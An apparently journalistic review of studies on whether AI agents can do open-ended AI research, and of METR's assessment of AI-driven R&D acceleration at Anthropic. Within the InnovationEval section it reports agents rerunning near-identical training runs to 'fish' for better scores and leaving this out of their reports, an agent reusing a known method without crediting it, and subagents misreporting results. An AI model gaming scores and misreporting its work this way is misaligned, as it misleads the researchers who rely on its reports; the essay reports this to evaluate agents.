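Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 inside OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold that works with models from different companies. Each had $3,000 in model credit, separate credit for renting graphics chips (GPUs), its own computer and full web access. It could start subagents, check its spending and the clock at any time, and send drafts to several AI reviewing tools. The agents initially had five days, but Kirgis and colleagues gave them a sixth after both handed in papers that their own AI reviewer had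 rated "weak reject". People also fixed a bug that kept crashing the scaffold and asked for a rewrite because the first versions were unreadable, but nobody helped with the research itself.

The original authors rejected both papers.

| Criterion | Personas paper | Paper on table models |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Significance | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Originality | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
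| Overall | 2 of 6 (reject) | 1 of 6 (strong reject) |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

David Africa, who reviewed the personas paper, found the experiments "bizarre, and hard to understand". The agent picked its five main traits by hand, and its results didn't hold up when it tested ten. It also trained the model on text full of words typical of each trait, then measured the trait partly by counting such words in the model's output, so some of its apparent success may have been circular. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the other paper, thought the agent's one positive result largely repeated earlier work. The agent's alarm did better than two existing methods on artificial changes to the data, scoring 0.76 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing, but it scored only 0.60 on real ones.

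The reviewers did like some of the work. Both thought the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas, and both were impressed by the literature reviews. Africa considered one side result potentially significant. Training a model narrowly on harmful answers can make it misbehave in unrelated situations, but the agent found that training only on the style of such answers did not have that effect.

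The agents handled the engineering better than the study's team had expected. They ran hundreds of experiments and compiled complete papers without help, and one of them worked out why four rented machines kept crashing. Before the experiment, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered the question predicted that at least one agent would get stuck in a loop of errors. Their median estimate of the chance of a paper worth accepting was 30%.

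### Where the agents went wrong

Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and traced the rejections to five failures, beginning with poor judgement about how much evidence a good paper needs. The agents tested promising ideas on small data sets that they had made up or picked by hand, and dropped the ideas when the results were disappointing. They also began with their most ambitious hypothesis each time. If a quick test misses a real effect half the time, an agent that works like this will discard half of its correct ideas, starting with the best. Africa noticed the hypotheses growing narrower and less interesting as the run went on.

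The agents also backtracked badly. They reran experiments and added checks, but never abandoned a failing project and started again. They could have done so by giving the question to a subagent that knew nothing about the earlier attempts. The agent working on table models ruled out six approaches in its first fourteen hours. With more than a hundred hours left, it decided that no alarm based on the model's internal workings could beat ordinary methods, and wrote a paper arguing this. Nguyen called the argument "proof by example", since a handful of failures can't show that no such alarm would work. He did agree, from his own experience, that the signals the agent had tried don't work.

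The third failure was that the agents responded to criticism without creativity. The AI reviewers saw many of the same flaws as the human experts. One AI reviewer pointed out that six failed statistics don't establish that no advantage exists, which is close to what Nguyen wrote. The agents responded by adding caveats and shrinking their claims until the papers were honest but not worth publishing. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient tool, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

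The agents also used their resources poorly. They spent only $1,130 and $1,235 out of $3,000, according to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. One agent declared itself finished seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that models trained on human writing have a poor sense of how much an agent can do in an hour, which can include rereading and revising a whole paper many times.

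Finally, the agents lost track of their instructions. Both papers ran onto a tenth page when the limit was nine, which would have been enough for NeurIPS to reject them unread. The main text of the personas paper had no plots of its results and cited 16 works, while the original had 15 plots and cited 52 works. Only one of the two agents used the paid credit for the best reviewing tool.

The agents' failures did not include cheating. Both agents started with claims that would have appealed more to readers, and dropped them when the evidence contradicted them. Subagents made up or misreported results five times, and the agent in charge caught every case before the final draft.

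The collaborators disagree about the cause. Some see a lack of creativity, while others think the agents committed to an early conclusion and then reasoned badly from it. The cause affects how long the problem will last. An agent that has good ideas but can't abandon a bad one might do much better if its software made it start afresh every day, a change a developer could make in an afternoon. Restarting won't help if the agent has no further ideas once the obvious ones fail.

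### How much do two rejections show?

To check whether OpenClaw was limiting the model, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the table-model question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. This agent made the opposite mistake with its budget. It used up the $3,000 in a little over two days, mostly on testing hypotheses, and had only a few hundred dollars left to write the paper. It used a real data set, whereas the first agent had relied almost entirely on artificial changes, but its experiments were still too small and it still contributed nothing new. The researchers had also asked Claude Fable 5 to improve the OpenClaw setup after reading the logs of two pilot runs. Fable 5 made sweeping changes based on single examples, much as the agents had done in their research.

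The study's largest gap is the lack of a human comparison. Nobody gave a capable researcher new to the topic the same six days, and the original authors had taken months and used far more computing power. Many such researchers would presumably have written something that NeurIPS would reject, as it does most papers by people. The agents finished early and left money unspent, which suggests that they weren't short of time, but this doesn't show how a person would have scored.

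The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own views of the right answer. Africa complained that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper", though he said he wouldn't put that in a real review. An outside reviewer couldn't have made that objection. Still, the length limit and the missing plots are matters of fact, as is the leap from a few failed signals to a claim of general impossibility. A friendlier reviewer might have given the personas paper a 3, which is still a rejection.

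Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, the Princeton researchers who conceived the project, expect AI to take decades to transform the economy. They acknowledge in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) that their known position could have influenced the work. They brought in collaborators who disagree with them and released reviews and logs, though not yet the logs for the paper that was still private. The project covered only two questions, which is a very small sample even when each is studied carefully. Both agents ran on a model that Anthropic has since replaced twice, and the pilot runs showed that the results depend on the model's settings. Without extended reasoning, Opus 4.8 skimmed the literature and produced papers so poor that the team didn't send them to the original authors.

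### Rediscovering a training method

Epoch AI's InnovationEval compares an agent's invention with one that people have already made, using the same measurements for both, rather than asking experts for their opinion. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the first results. Two agents had to find a new way to improve a language model after pretraining, and their methods were compared with SDPO (Self-Distillation Policy Optimization), a technique neither agent had seen.

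SDPO comes from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter and colleagues, 2026). In ordinary reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model that writes a faulty answer learns only that the whole answer failed. With SDPO, the same model goes over its answer again, this time with some feedback in front of it, such as a correct solution. At every point in the answer it works out what it would have been likely to write next, had it known. Training then moves its original predictions towards the ones it makes with hindsight. In the notation of *Restoring the Sweet Spot* (2026), slightly simplified, training minimises

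L = Σₜ KL( π(· | x, y₍<ₜ₎) ‖ π(· | x, f, y₍<ₜ₎) )

Here *x* is the question, *y*₍<ₜ₎ is the answer before fragment *t*, *f* is the feedback, and π gives the model's probabilities for the next fragment. KL measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. Each update holds the predictions made with feedback fixed and moves the predictions made without it toward them, so the model learns from its own hindsight without an outside teacher. If a program is correct except that a loop stops one step early, the two sets of predictions will differ mostly at that point, so training will mostly correct that fragment.

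Owen and Bye gave Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol a strong existing method to beat, with 3,000 GPU-hours each (one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour) and no internet access. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. Sol achieved a small improvement, apparently by copying methods it already had access to.

On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain over the existing method. But it made training much slower, and the existing method could have used that extra time too. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar amounts of real time, and counted only the part of Sol's method that was within the rules, the figure fell to 15%. With hypothetical scores of 50 for the existing method and 60 for SDPO, Sol's method would score 53.5 on the generous reading and 51.5 after the adjustments.

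Both agents had also inflated their results by repeating almost identical training runs and keeping the best. Scores vary between runs of the same method because training involves chance. If the standard deviation is one point, the best of ten runs will on average score about 1.5 points above the method's true average, so a useless change can look like progress. The transcripts show that both models recognised this and went ahead anyway. Fable 5 wrote that some of its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). It mentioned the reruns in its report only in passing and for only some of the measurements, while Sol left them out of its report entirely.

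The agents behaved very differently in the shadow evaluations, where they were, if anything, too scrupulous. Sol took part in both studies, with somewhat different settings. When it worked on the alarm for table models, it registered its hypotheses in advance and reported that they had failed. The most likely explanation is that InnovationEval had a number that a rerun could push up, while a paper for expert readers has no such number. If so, a laboratory can't assume that a model that is honest on one assignment will be honest on the next.

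### Agents that knew the answer

OpenAI and Anthropic released newer models while Epoch AI was finishing the study. The newer models' training data probably included the SDPO paper, since they showed signs of having memorised its details. Testing them therefore couldn't show whether they would have invented the method, but it could show whether an agent that knows a good idea can make it work.

GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO. It searched the code it was given for the term "SDPO", but didn't mention SDPO in its report or acknowledge that the method came from earlier work. Fable 5.1 also began to build SDPO but gave up after several bad results. In another run, Owen and Bye gave Fable 5 the text of the SDPO paper. None of these models matched the original result.

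When an agent in the shadow evaluations dropped a hypothesis after a few weak experiments, nobody could be sure that the hypothesis was any good. Fable 5.1, however, dropped SDPO, which was known to work. A machine learning experiment can run without an error message and still fail because of a badly chosen setting or a subtle bug, so the researcher has to judge whether the idea or its execution was at fault. Owen and Bye conclude that having ideas and carrying them out are both still bottlenecks. Kirgis and colleagues, who saw agents complete all of the engineering, seem to disagree. The two findings are compatible if agents can get experiments to run but often can't tell why one went wrong.

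InnovationEval has limits too. It has used only one target method so far, and Owen and Bye chose one that had succeeded. Researchers presumably try many ideas that lead nowhere for each one that works as well as SDPO, and most of them would not produce a method as good with 3,000 GPU-hours. An agent could therefore fall well short of this standard and still be a useful colleague. The test may also have been unfair to Fable 5, because Anthropic deliberately limited that model's abilities in frontier AI research. Kirgis and colleagues gave this as the reason they couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model. Each target also has a short useful life, because it no longer works as a test once new models have been trained on text about it.

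### Things an intern would notice

Judgement also matters in much smaller decisions, such as whether a data set is still good enough for the field or whether an instruction makes sense. *Act As a Real Researcher* (Wang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) presents AARRI-Bench, a benchmark of 82 tasks that test such decisions. The contributors, from undergraduate interns to senior doctoral students, based the tasks on trouble they had had with agents in their own research. They looked for tasks that are easy for people and hard for agents.

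Claude Opus 4.7 in a very simple scaffold (the software around the model) called Mini-SWE-Agent completed 68.3% of the tasks, the most of any of the 16 combinations of model and scaffold. The same model completed 64.6% and 62.2% in two more elaborate scaffolds. This is mild evidence against the idea that better scaffolds would have let the agents succeed in the shadow evaluations.

The breakdown by category gives critics less support. One category, which Wang and colleagues call "mindset", covers the willingness to disagree with an instruction and the ability to recognise a dead end. The best agent scored 76.9% on it (10 of 13 tasks), but only 57.1% (8 of 14) on hands-on work such as coding and setting up experiments. These samples are too small to support a strong conclusion. But if poor judgement were the agents' main weakness, the mindset score should have been the lower of the two.

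The contributors looked for agents' weak points, so 68.3% is not an estimate of how often agents get ordinary research decisions right. A fair reading is that in about a third of the cases where researchers had learned to expect trouble, agents in the spring of 2026 still missed details that a beginner would see.

### Better than the experts at choosing experiments?

The best evidence against the critics comes from a newer benchmark, *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), which tests how well models choose experiments and draw conclusions from them, one component of research taste. It has eight open-ended tasks resembling research at a leading AI company. So that coding skill doesn't affect the scores, the model under test only designs the experiments, while a separate agent, the same one for every model, writes the code and reports the results. A run ends after 40 hours of computing on an H100, a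 powerful AI chip, or 120 hours of elapsed time.

Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task, and used the best expert attempt at each task as the standard. A model that matches the expert's score using half as much computing for its experiments has a multiplier of two. The best of the 20 models, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. On average, its runs cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts'.

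This contradicts the claim that AI has no research judgement. In the shadow evaluations, agents chose weak experiments and misread the outcomes. Here, a model released a few months later chose experiments and interpreted outcomes better than specialists did. However, the lower end of the interval is only just above the experts, and so few people attempted each task that the best human attempt might not be very hard to beat. Outsiders can't examine the tasks, which Sherburn has kept private so that models don't train on them.

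The trend depends on the measure. The multiplier for frontier models has doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every fourteen months before. Measured by final scores, the doubling time has stayed at 14.6 months. The two measures can differ because progress on a hard problem usually slows over time. For example, if an expert reaches a score of 70 after 20 hours of computing and 72 after 40, a model that reaches 72 after 20 hours has a multiplier of two, although its score is only two points higher than the expert's at that point. The multiplier is more useful for estimating how much computing a laboratory could save, and the final score is more useful for judging whether models are finding answers that people would have missed.

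TasteVal doesn't test for every failure seen in the other studies. It gives the model a fixed problem and scores the attempt, so the model never has to decide whether the question was worth asking or whether the result would interest anyone. Those decisions are harder to test because experts disagree about them. Anthropic built a benchmark of researchers' preferences between AI safety proposals and looked for cases on which people agree, but it still estimated that another researcher would agree with the benchmark's answer only 77% of the time.

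### Why mathematics looks different

Mathematicians have better reasons than AI researchers to take AI seriously as a source of original ideas. An unreleased OpenAI model disproved a geometry conjecture that Paul Erdős proposed 80 years ago. Erdős wanted to know, for a given number of points on a flat surface, how many pairs can be exactly the same fixed distance apart. Four points at the corners of a square give four such pairs, and four points that form two equilateral triangles with a shared side give five. For large numbers of points, Erdős thought he knew essentially the best arrangement, but the model found a better one.

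The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* relays the reactions of mathematicians whom OpenAI had consulted about a proof its model produced. Timothy Gowers of Cambridge wrote that no earlier AI-generated proof had come close to the same standard. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto called it the only interesting result AI had produced autonomously so far. People had tried and failed to solve the problem, and OpenAI reportedly hadn't built the model for it. Human mathematicians had to rewrite the proof to make it clear. The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that Zvi reported in November would be a much greater achievement, if it survives examination.

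The Intrinsic Perspective is more doubtful that the Erdős result shows progress. OpenAI had probably tried many open Erdős problems until it solved one, and a good mathematician later got ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which was already on sale, to produce the same result. So the new model may not have been much more capable than the old one. The mathematics is still new, though, and the repeated result suggests that an existing model had the ability before anybody thought to use it.

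Ease of checking probably explains much of the difference between mathematics and AI research. Suppose a model's ideas are right once in a hundred tries. That rate can be productive in mathematics, where a programmer can have the model write proofs in a language such as Lean, let a computer check them all overnight and throw away the 99 failures. It is far too low for AI research, where each idea may need a training run that takes hours or days, and then an expert has to work out whether the gain is real and whether somebody has done it before. If each idea takes an expert a day to judge, finding the one good idea takes a hundred days.

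Mathematics is well suited to reinforcement learning because answers are easy to check, but there is no comparable reward signal for a paper that changes how people think about a problem.

A score alone is not enough. InnovationEval had one, and the agents searched for results that scored well by chance. A proof checker takes almost no compute to run and is very hard to fool, while scoring a training run takes a lot of compute and the result depends partly on luck. A proof checker also can't show which theorems are worth proving. Erdős had supplied the problem, and his name guaranteed that people would care about the answer.

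Some AI research does resemble mathematics in this respect. Anyone can check that a program runs faster and gives the same output, and companies already use agents to make their systems more efficient. Kirgis and colleagues admit that they don't know how much of frontier AI development depends on open-ended research and how much consists of improving well-defined scores. If most of it is the second kind, agents could greatly speed up AI development even if no conference would accept the papers they write.

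### How quickly could the gap close?

The people who ran these studies don't regard the failures as permanent. Owen and Bye write that AI is far from automating AI research at present, but that progress has been exceptionally fast and recent models do far better on their test than models from a year ago would have. They plan to repeat the test with new methods as targets. Kapoor and Narayanan expect quick progress wherever results are easy to verify, but they don't expect this to bring broad recursive self-improvement. They say that someone has to measure how soon better training or scaffolds could overcome agents' lack of creativity and judgement. They plan to run shadow evaluations regularly, with more papers and stronger models, including Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5.

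Training a model to have better judgement requires some way of recognising good judgement, and the shadow evaluations suggest that AI reviewers might provide one. They repeatedly rejected the agents' papers, and for many of the right reasons. If they can tell good research from bad, a company could use their verdicts as a reward and train models on research in almost the same way as it now trains them on mathematics. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have seemed just as accurate. A laboratory could test this by mixing the agents' papers with unpublished work that experts admire and checking whether the AI reviewers pick out the good ones.

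## How much is AI already speeding up AI development?

The best evidence of how much agents already speed up AI development, despite their weaknesses in open-ended research, comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (5 November 2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. METR was very uncertain about both conclusions, and outsiders can't check them properly because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

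### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts their effort at about two and a half full-time people. The staff held about fifteen interviews and studied benchmark scores for unreleased models, the computing power used for training, headcount, spending on agents, and records of which employees had contributed to which advances. They also saw data on how much more efficient Anthropic's training methods had become.

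In return, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report. According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR submitted about 100 pages. METR kept the right to reveal how much access it had, that Anthropic had made redactions, and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, as they did. That material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

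Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that the exact causes of the speedup were commercially sensitive and that revealing them would show other companies how to go faster. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

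METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to AI companies in future if it criticised redactions. Anthropic's own interests conflicted. It was about to sell shares to the public, and investors would presumably welcome faster progress, but the same finding made its August safety report look too reassuring.

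METR saw all the evidence, but wrote that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions disagreements within the team, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the doubling as the judgement of most, but not all, of the METR staff involved.

### From benchmark scores to 1.9x

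The main figure METR could publish comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. Researchers build such an index by estimating a difficulty for every benchmark and an ability for every model, choosing the values that best explain all the scores together. If a model gets 90% on an easy test and 20% on a hard one, its index score is the level of ability that best fits both results. This lets researchers compare new models with older ones that took different tests.

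METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a forum user who redrew METR's chart puts the recent pace at about 29 points a year, which implies about 15 points a year before. At the old pace, a 29-point gain would have taken nearly two years, so METR describes the past year as containing roughly two years of historical progress.

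The points have no natural meaning, but when they rise steadily, the time horizon grows exponentially. If they rose twice as fast, the horizon would double in half the time, for example every four months instead of every eight.

The confidence interval doesn't account for every choice METR had to make in its analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that alternative choices gave estimates from 1.1x, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9x, which would mean Anthropic made almost three years of progress in one. METR also drew on evidence it couldn't publish in reaching its overall judgement, and would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3x or 3x.

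The estimate drops to 1.4x when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later growth look faster than it was. It also suggested that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make competitors' scores a poor guide to Anthropic's progress. The first explanation would mean 1.9x is too high, while the second would support it over 1.4x. The published evidence doesn't settle which is right.

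### Does the index exaggerate?

AECI concentrates on tasks that are easy to check, so its scores could rise faster than the models' ability to do messier work. But if AECI had always overstated progress by half, the old and new pace would both be too high by the same proportion, and the ratio between them would still be 1.9.

The bias matters only if it grew after October 2025, which could have happened if Anthropic trained more on tasks that resemble the benchmarks. Benchmark trends don't always match trends in real work, as Naam found in OpenAI's records. He used little Anthropic data because the company hasn't released anything as detailed, so outsiders can't make the same comparison for Claude.

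Saturation could push the estimate the other way. Once models get nearly full marks on a test, a better model can't score much higher. METR notes that this is increasingly true of Anthropic's benchmarks. The index may therefore miss some of the latest progress.

The starting pace is a bigger problem for the estimate. METR thinks that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If its normal pace had been 20 points a year instead of 15, the recent 29-point rise would be an acceleration of only 1.45x.

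The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, gives a reason to suspect that METR's baseline was slow. On Epoch AI's public index, OpenAI's models caused the industry's best score to start rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared. Anthropic's models showed no such acceleration until late 2025, so METR's baseline covers a period when Anthropic had not yet made the gain its main competitor had. This fits the lower figure of 1.4x for all developers.

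### One jump or a steeper line?

Mythos Preview, which METR tested in March 2026, was a much larger advance than Anthropic's models usually are. The title of one analysis, *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, indicates its size. A jump like this can look like a lasting acceleration even if progress then returns to its old pace. For example, if an index normally climbs 15 points a year and one exceptional model adds an extra 10, the index rises 25 points that year, about 1.7 times the usual amount, then 15 again the next year.

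Zvi concedes that the released models alone don't rule out this explanation. The three unreleased models that Anthropic finished training between July and October make it much less convincing, because progress stayed fast after Mythos. Infobae reports that METR included newer models that Anthropic had not yet released, which explains why METR's estimate is higher than the 1.7x in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 (Anthropic's report on the model's abilities and risks).

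According to nostalgebraist, the faster growth since late 2025 is visible in Epoch AI's index of public models. But the case for a steeper trend, rather than a single jump, depends much more on scores that nobody outside Anthropic can reproduce.

The data could also reflect both a jump and faster growth. dprkay found that METR's data fit quite well with a jump at Mythos followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before, or 1.69 times after allowing ten weeks for Anthropic's researchers to start benefiting from Mythos. dprkay's best guess is that the acceleration was around 1.5x for much of 2026 and reached about 2x only recently. These are one person's fits to a small number of points, made with Claude's help, and dprkay warns that the whole pattern could be noise. The fits suggest that treating Mythos as a one-off would reduce METR's estimate but not eliminate the acceleration.

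### What caused it?

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic used more and more compute before and after October 2025, and this presumably explains some of its progress in both periods. But if its compute use grew no faster in the second period, it can't explain why progress sped up.

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, but called this figure substantially uncertain. On the central estimate, Anthropic's pace rose to 1.9x its earlier level. AI's share of that increase would be 80% of 0.9, or 0.72, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7x. The same calculation gives about 1.2x if the true acceleration is 1.3x, and 2.6x if it is 3x. These figures exclude the help that Anthropic's researchers were already getting from Claude in 2024 and 2025, because that help is part of the baseline.

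AI now helps mostly as an assistant. Anthropic's staff told METR that fully autonomous contributions play a smaller role, and METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. But researchers reported "signs of life", suggesting that this might change soon.

The acceleration is harder to explain than to measure, because other things changed at the same time. By dprkay's count, METR's report quotes eleven researchers, two of whom mentioned hiring. One considered it the biggest factor, and the other ranked it among the two biggest. Another researcher preferred a non-AI explanation that Anthropic redacted. METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025.

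Anthropic has also said that human research produced the gains it could identify in Mythos Preview. It interviewed the people responsible, who confirmed they had made the advances without significant help from the models of the time. The company called this its most direct evidence but the hardest to substantiate publicly, because the details are sensitive. Ryan Greenblatt suggested that larger or better pretraining might have contributed to the gains.

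If Anthropic is right about Mythos, part of the rise on METR's chart had little to do with AI assistance. This doesn't contradict the 80%, which describes October 2026, when Anthropic's staff had been using much stronger models for months. But it means nobody can work out AI's share from the chart alone.

nostalgebraist goes further and asks whether AI assistance is needed to explain the acceleration at all. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's speedup in 2024, because they weren't good enough. If large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning doubled OpenAI's pace, it could have done the same for Anthropic a year later. The industry as a whole hasn't doubled its pace twice and ended up four times as fast. Each of the two companies has doubled its own pace once.

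METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule this out, since a company can move computing power from pretraining to reinforcement learning without increasing the total any faster. The better reply is that METR saw Anthropic's internal data on both kinds of training and still attributed most of the current acceleration to AI. However, Anthropic redacted the detailed evidence on algorithmic progress, so this reply depends on trusting METR's judgement.

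Scores from future models could help distinguish between the explanations. If Anthropic simply adopted a powerful technique late, its scores should continue along the new, steeper line and might slow down once most of the gains from the technique have been made. If AI assistance is the main cause and keeps improving, the line should become even steeper, unless something else holds research back.

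### What Anthropic told the public

Anthropic's published estimates were lower than METR's, and its earlier ones were based on weak evidence. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued, based partly on a staff survey, that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. METR reviewed the report and found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because it was small and gave respondents too few answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion only because other evidence had since shown that the model couldn't do research in key fields.

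By August, Anthropic was saying publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa compares this with the private version of the same risk report, which METR read. The private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also considered an overall speedup above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a 1.97x acceleration, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

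Nobody can measure the pace of AI research precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. The wording still mattered, because Anthropic has committed to thresholds at which it should treat its models as more dangerous. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but it also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR judged that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

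In September, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speedup at 1.5x or more. The rise from that figure to 1.7x for Haiku 5.5 and METR's 1.9x does not show that research was speeding up week by week, because the Opus figure is a lower limit and the difference between the other two comes from adding more models.

On the day METR published its assessment, McCandlish said many of its conclusions matched his own, but he found it hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. He promised the company would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including its position under its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards Anthropic considers necessary as models become more capable.

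### What the code counts leave out

Anthropic's code output has grown much more than its pace of development. The amount of code each engineer merged per day was steady from 2021 to 2024. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running code instead of only suggesting it, and climbed faster in 2026, when models could work alone for longer. By the second quarter of 2026, it was eight times the 2024 level. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because the measure counts lines of code and ignores their quality.

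The share of code that Claude writes is even less informative. It was over 80% in May 2026, but most of that code could be an addition to what engineers wrote before, rather than a replacement for it. If an engineer merges eight times as much code as before and Claude writes 80% of it, the other 20% is still 1.6 times the engineer's former output. Claude's true share was somewhat higher than 80%, so the human part was smaller than this.

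The effect of more code on research output depends on how much coding contributes to research. In a simple economic model, research output is proportional to code raised to a power that reflects this contribution. If that power is one third and everything else stays the same, eight times as much code doubles research output, since 8^(1/3) = 2. If half of the new total is padding, useful code has grown only fourfold and research output grows about 1.6-fold. Kwa's estimate of more than 2x assumes no padding, an assumption that Anthropic's own warning gives reason to doubt.

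Anthropic's index of research automation covers more than coding. In September 2026, the company said that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Leading means that Claude does the work under human supervision. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the index will be too high if Claude tends to overrate AI's role.

Several forecasts of automated research in 2027 extend this trend, but it is a poor measure of speed. The share of work that Claude leads grew more than 26-fold in six months, and nobody thinks Anthropic's pace changed nearly that much. Claude could also take over many routine tasks without removing the decisions that delay a project. The index is more useful as a record of how Anthropic divides work between people and AI, and it supports what METR heard in interviews. Claude does much more than it did in the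 winter, but people still supervise it.

### Twelve times as productive?

Anthropic's employees report the largest effects of all, and their estimates have risen with almost every new model.

| Date | Model | Average self-reported productivity |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.5x (survey of 16 people) |
| Spring 2026 | Mythos Preview | 4x |
| Mid-2026 | Mythos 5 | About 6x |
| October 2026 | Most capable internal model | About 12x |

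These figures come from different surveys and from informal polls in the company's Slack chat, so the increases are only approximate. METR gave the polls little weight because respondents had put little effort into their answers, and because individual productivity gains may not speed up the whole company as much.

According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the claim about Mythos Preview, taken literally, means that Anthropic would be just as well off with no AI if every technical employee did four hours of work in each hour. That work would include meetings, thinking and writing as well as coding. Redwood Research thought such a speedup very unlikely. By the same standard, an employee who is 12 times as productive would finish a month of work in less than two days.

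Employees may instead be estimating how much longer it would take to produce their current output by hand. Suppose an engineer who would previously have made one version of a chart asks Claude for twelve. Making all twelve by hand would take about twelve times as long as making one, so the engineer could honestly report a 12x uplift, even though the extra versions might add very little to the research.

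Even in February, employees' estimates were far above the effect on the whole company. That month, Dario Amodei told Dwarkesh Patel that coding models were giving a total speedup of perhaps 15–20%, while the 16 employees in Anthropic's survey reported an average of 2.5x. So a company whose staff report 12x could plausibly be progressing only twice as fast.

### How wrong can people be about their own speed?

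METR tested developers' impressions in a randomised trial in 2025. Experienced open-source programmers worked on real tasks in projects they knew well, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. They took about 20% longer with AI (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*), yet afterwards they believed it had cut their time by about 20%.

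The trial used tools from early 2025, so the slowdown is only of historical interest. The misjudgement is still relevant, because people may find it no easier now to estimate how long their work would have taken without AI. Participants in the trial were wrong by a factor of 1.5 (72 minutes versus 48). An error of that size would turn a true uplift of 8x into a reported 12x, which isn't enough to explain the gap between Anthropic's polls and METR's estimate. Either employees now misjudge the effect by much more, or a large increase in their own output has a much smaller effect on the company's progress.

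METR began a second trial in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools, but concluded that its results were unreliable. A growing number of developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. If those developers benefit most from AI, their absence makes the estimated speedup too low. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have changed who volunteered. Some developers also ran several agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long they spent on each task.

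So the best method for checking self-reports stopped working just as the tools got much better. A repeat at Anthropic would face the same difficulty, because some researchers would have to do randomly selected work without Claude.

How researchers ask the question also affects the answer. In a survey by METR (2026), respondents' median estimates were that AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR expected this difference because people who save time on one task may spend it on others that matter less. Looking back, respondents estimated that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when METR's first trial was under way and AI was slowing experienced programmers down. The two groups did different work, and the survey estimate was about value rather than speed, so the results don't strictly conflict, but they are a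 reason to be careful with the higher numbers.

In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its median researcher would trade 40% of their team's headcount to keep the best coding agents for three months. In a separate question, the median answer was 30% of the team's computing power. If a team of ten would be just as well off with six people and agents as with ten people and none, each person's output must be about 1.7 times as high with agents. That is well below 12x, even though these researchers use agents heavily. At OpenAI's customer prices, the median researcher's daily use in October would have cost $2,400, 62% more than in September. However, the 1.7x estimate is based on a hypothetical trade that no team actually had to make.

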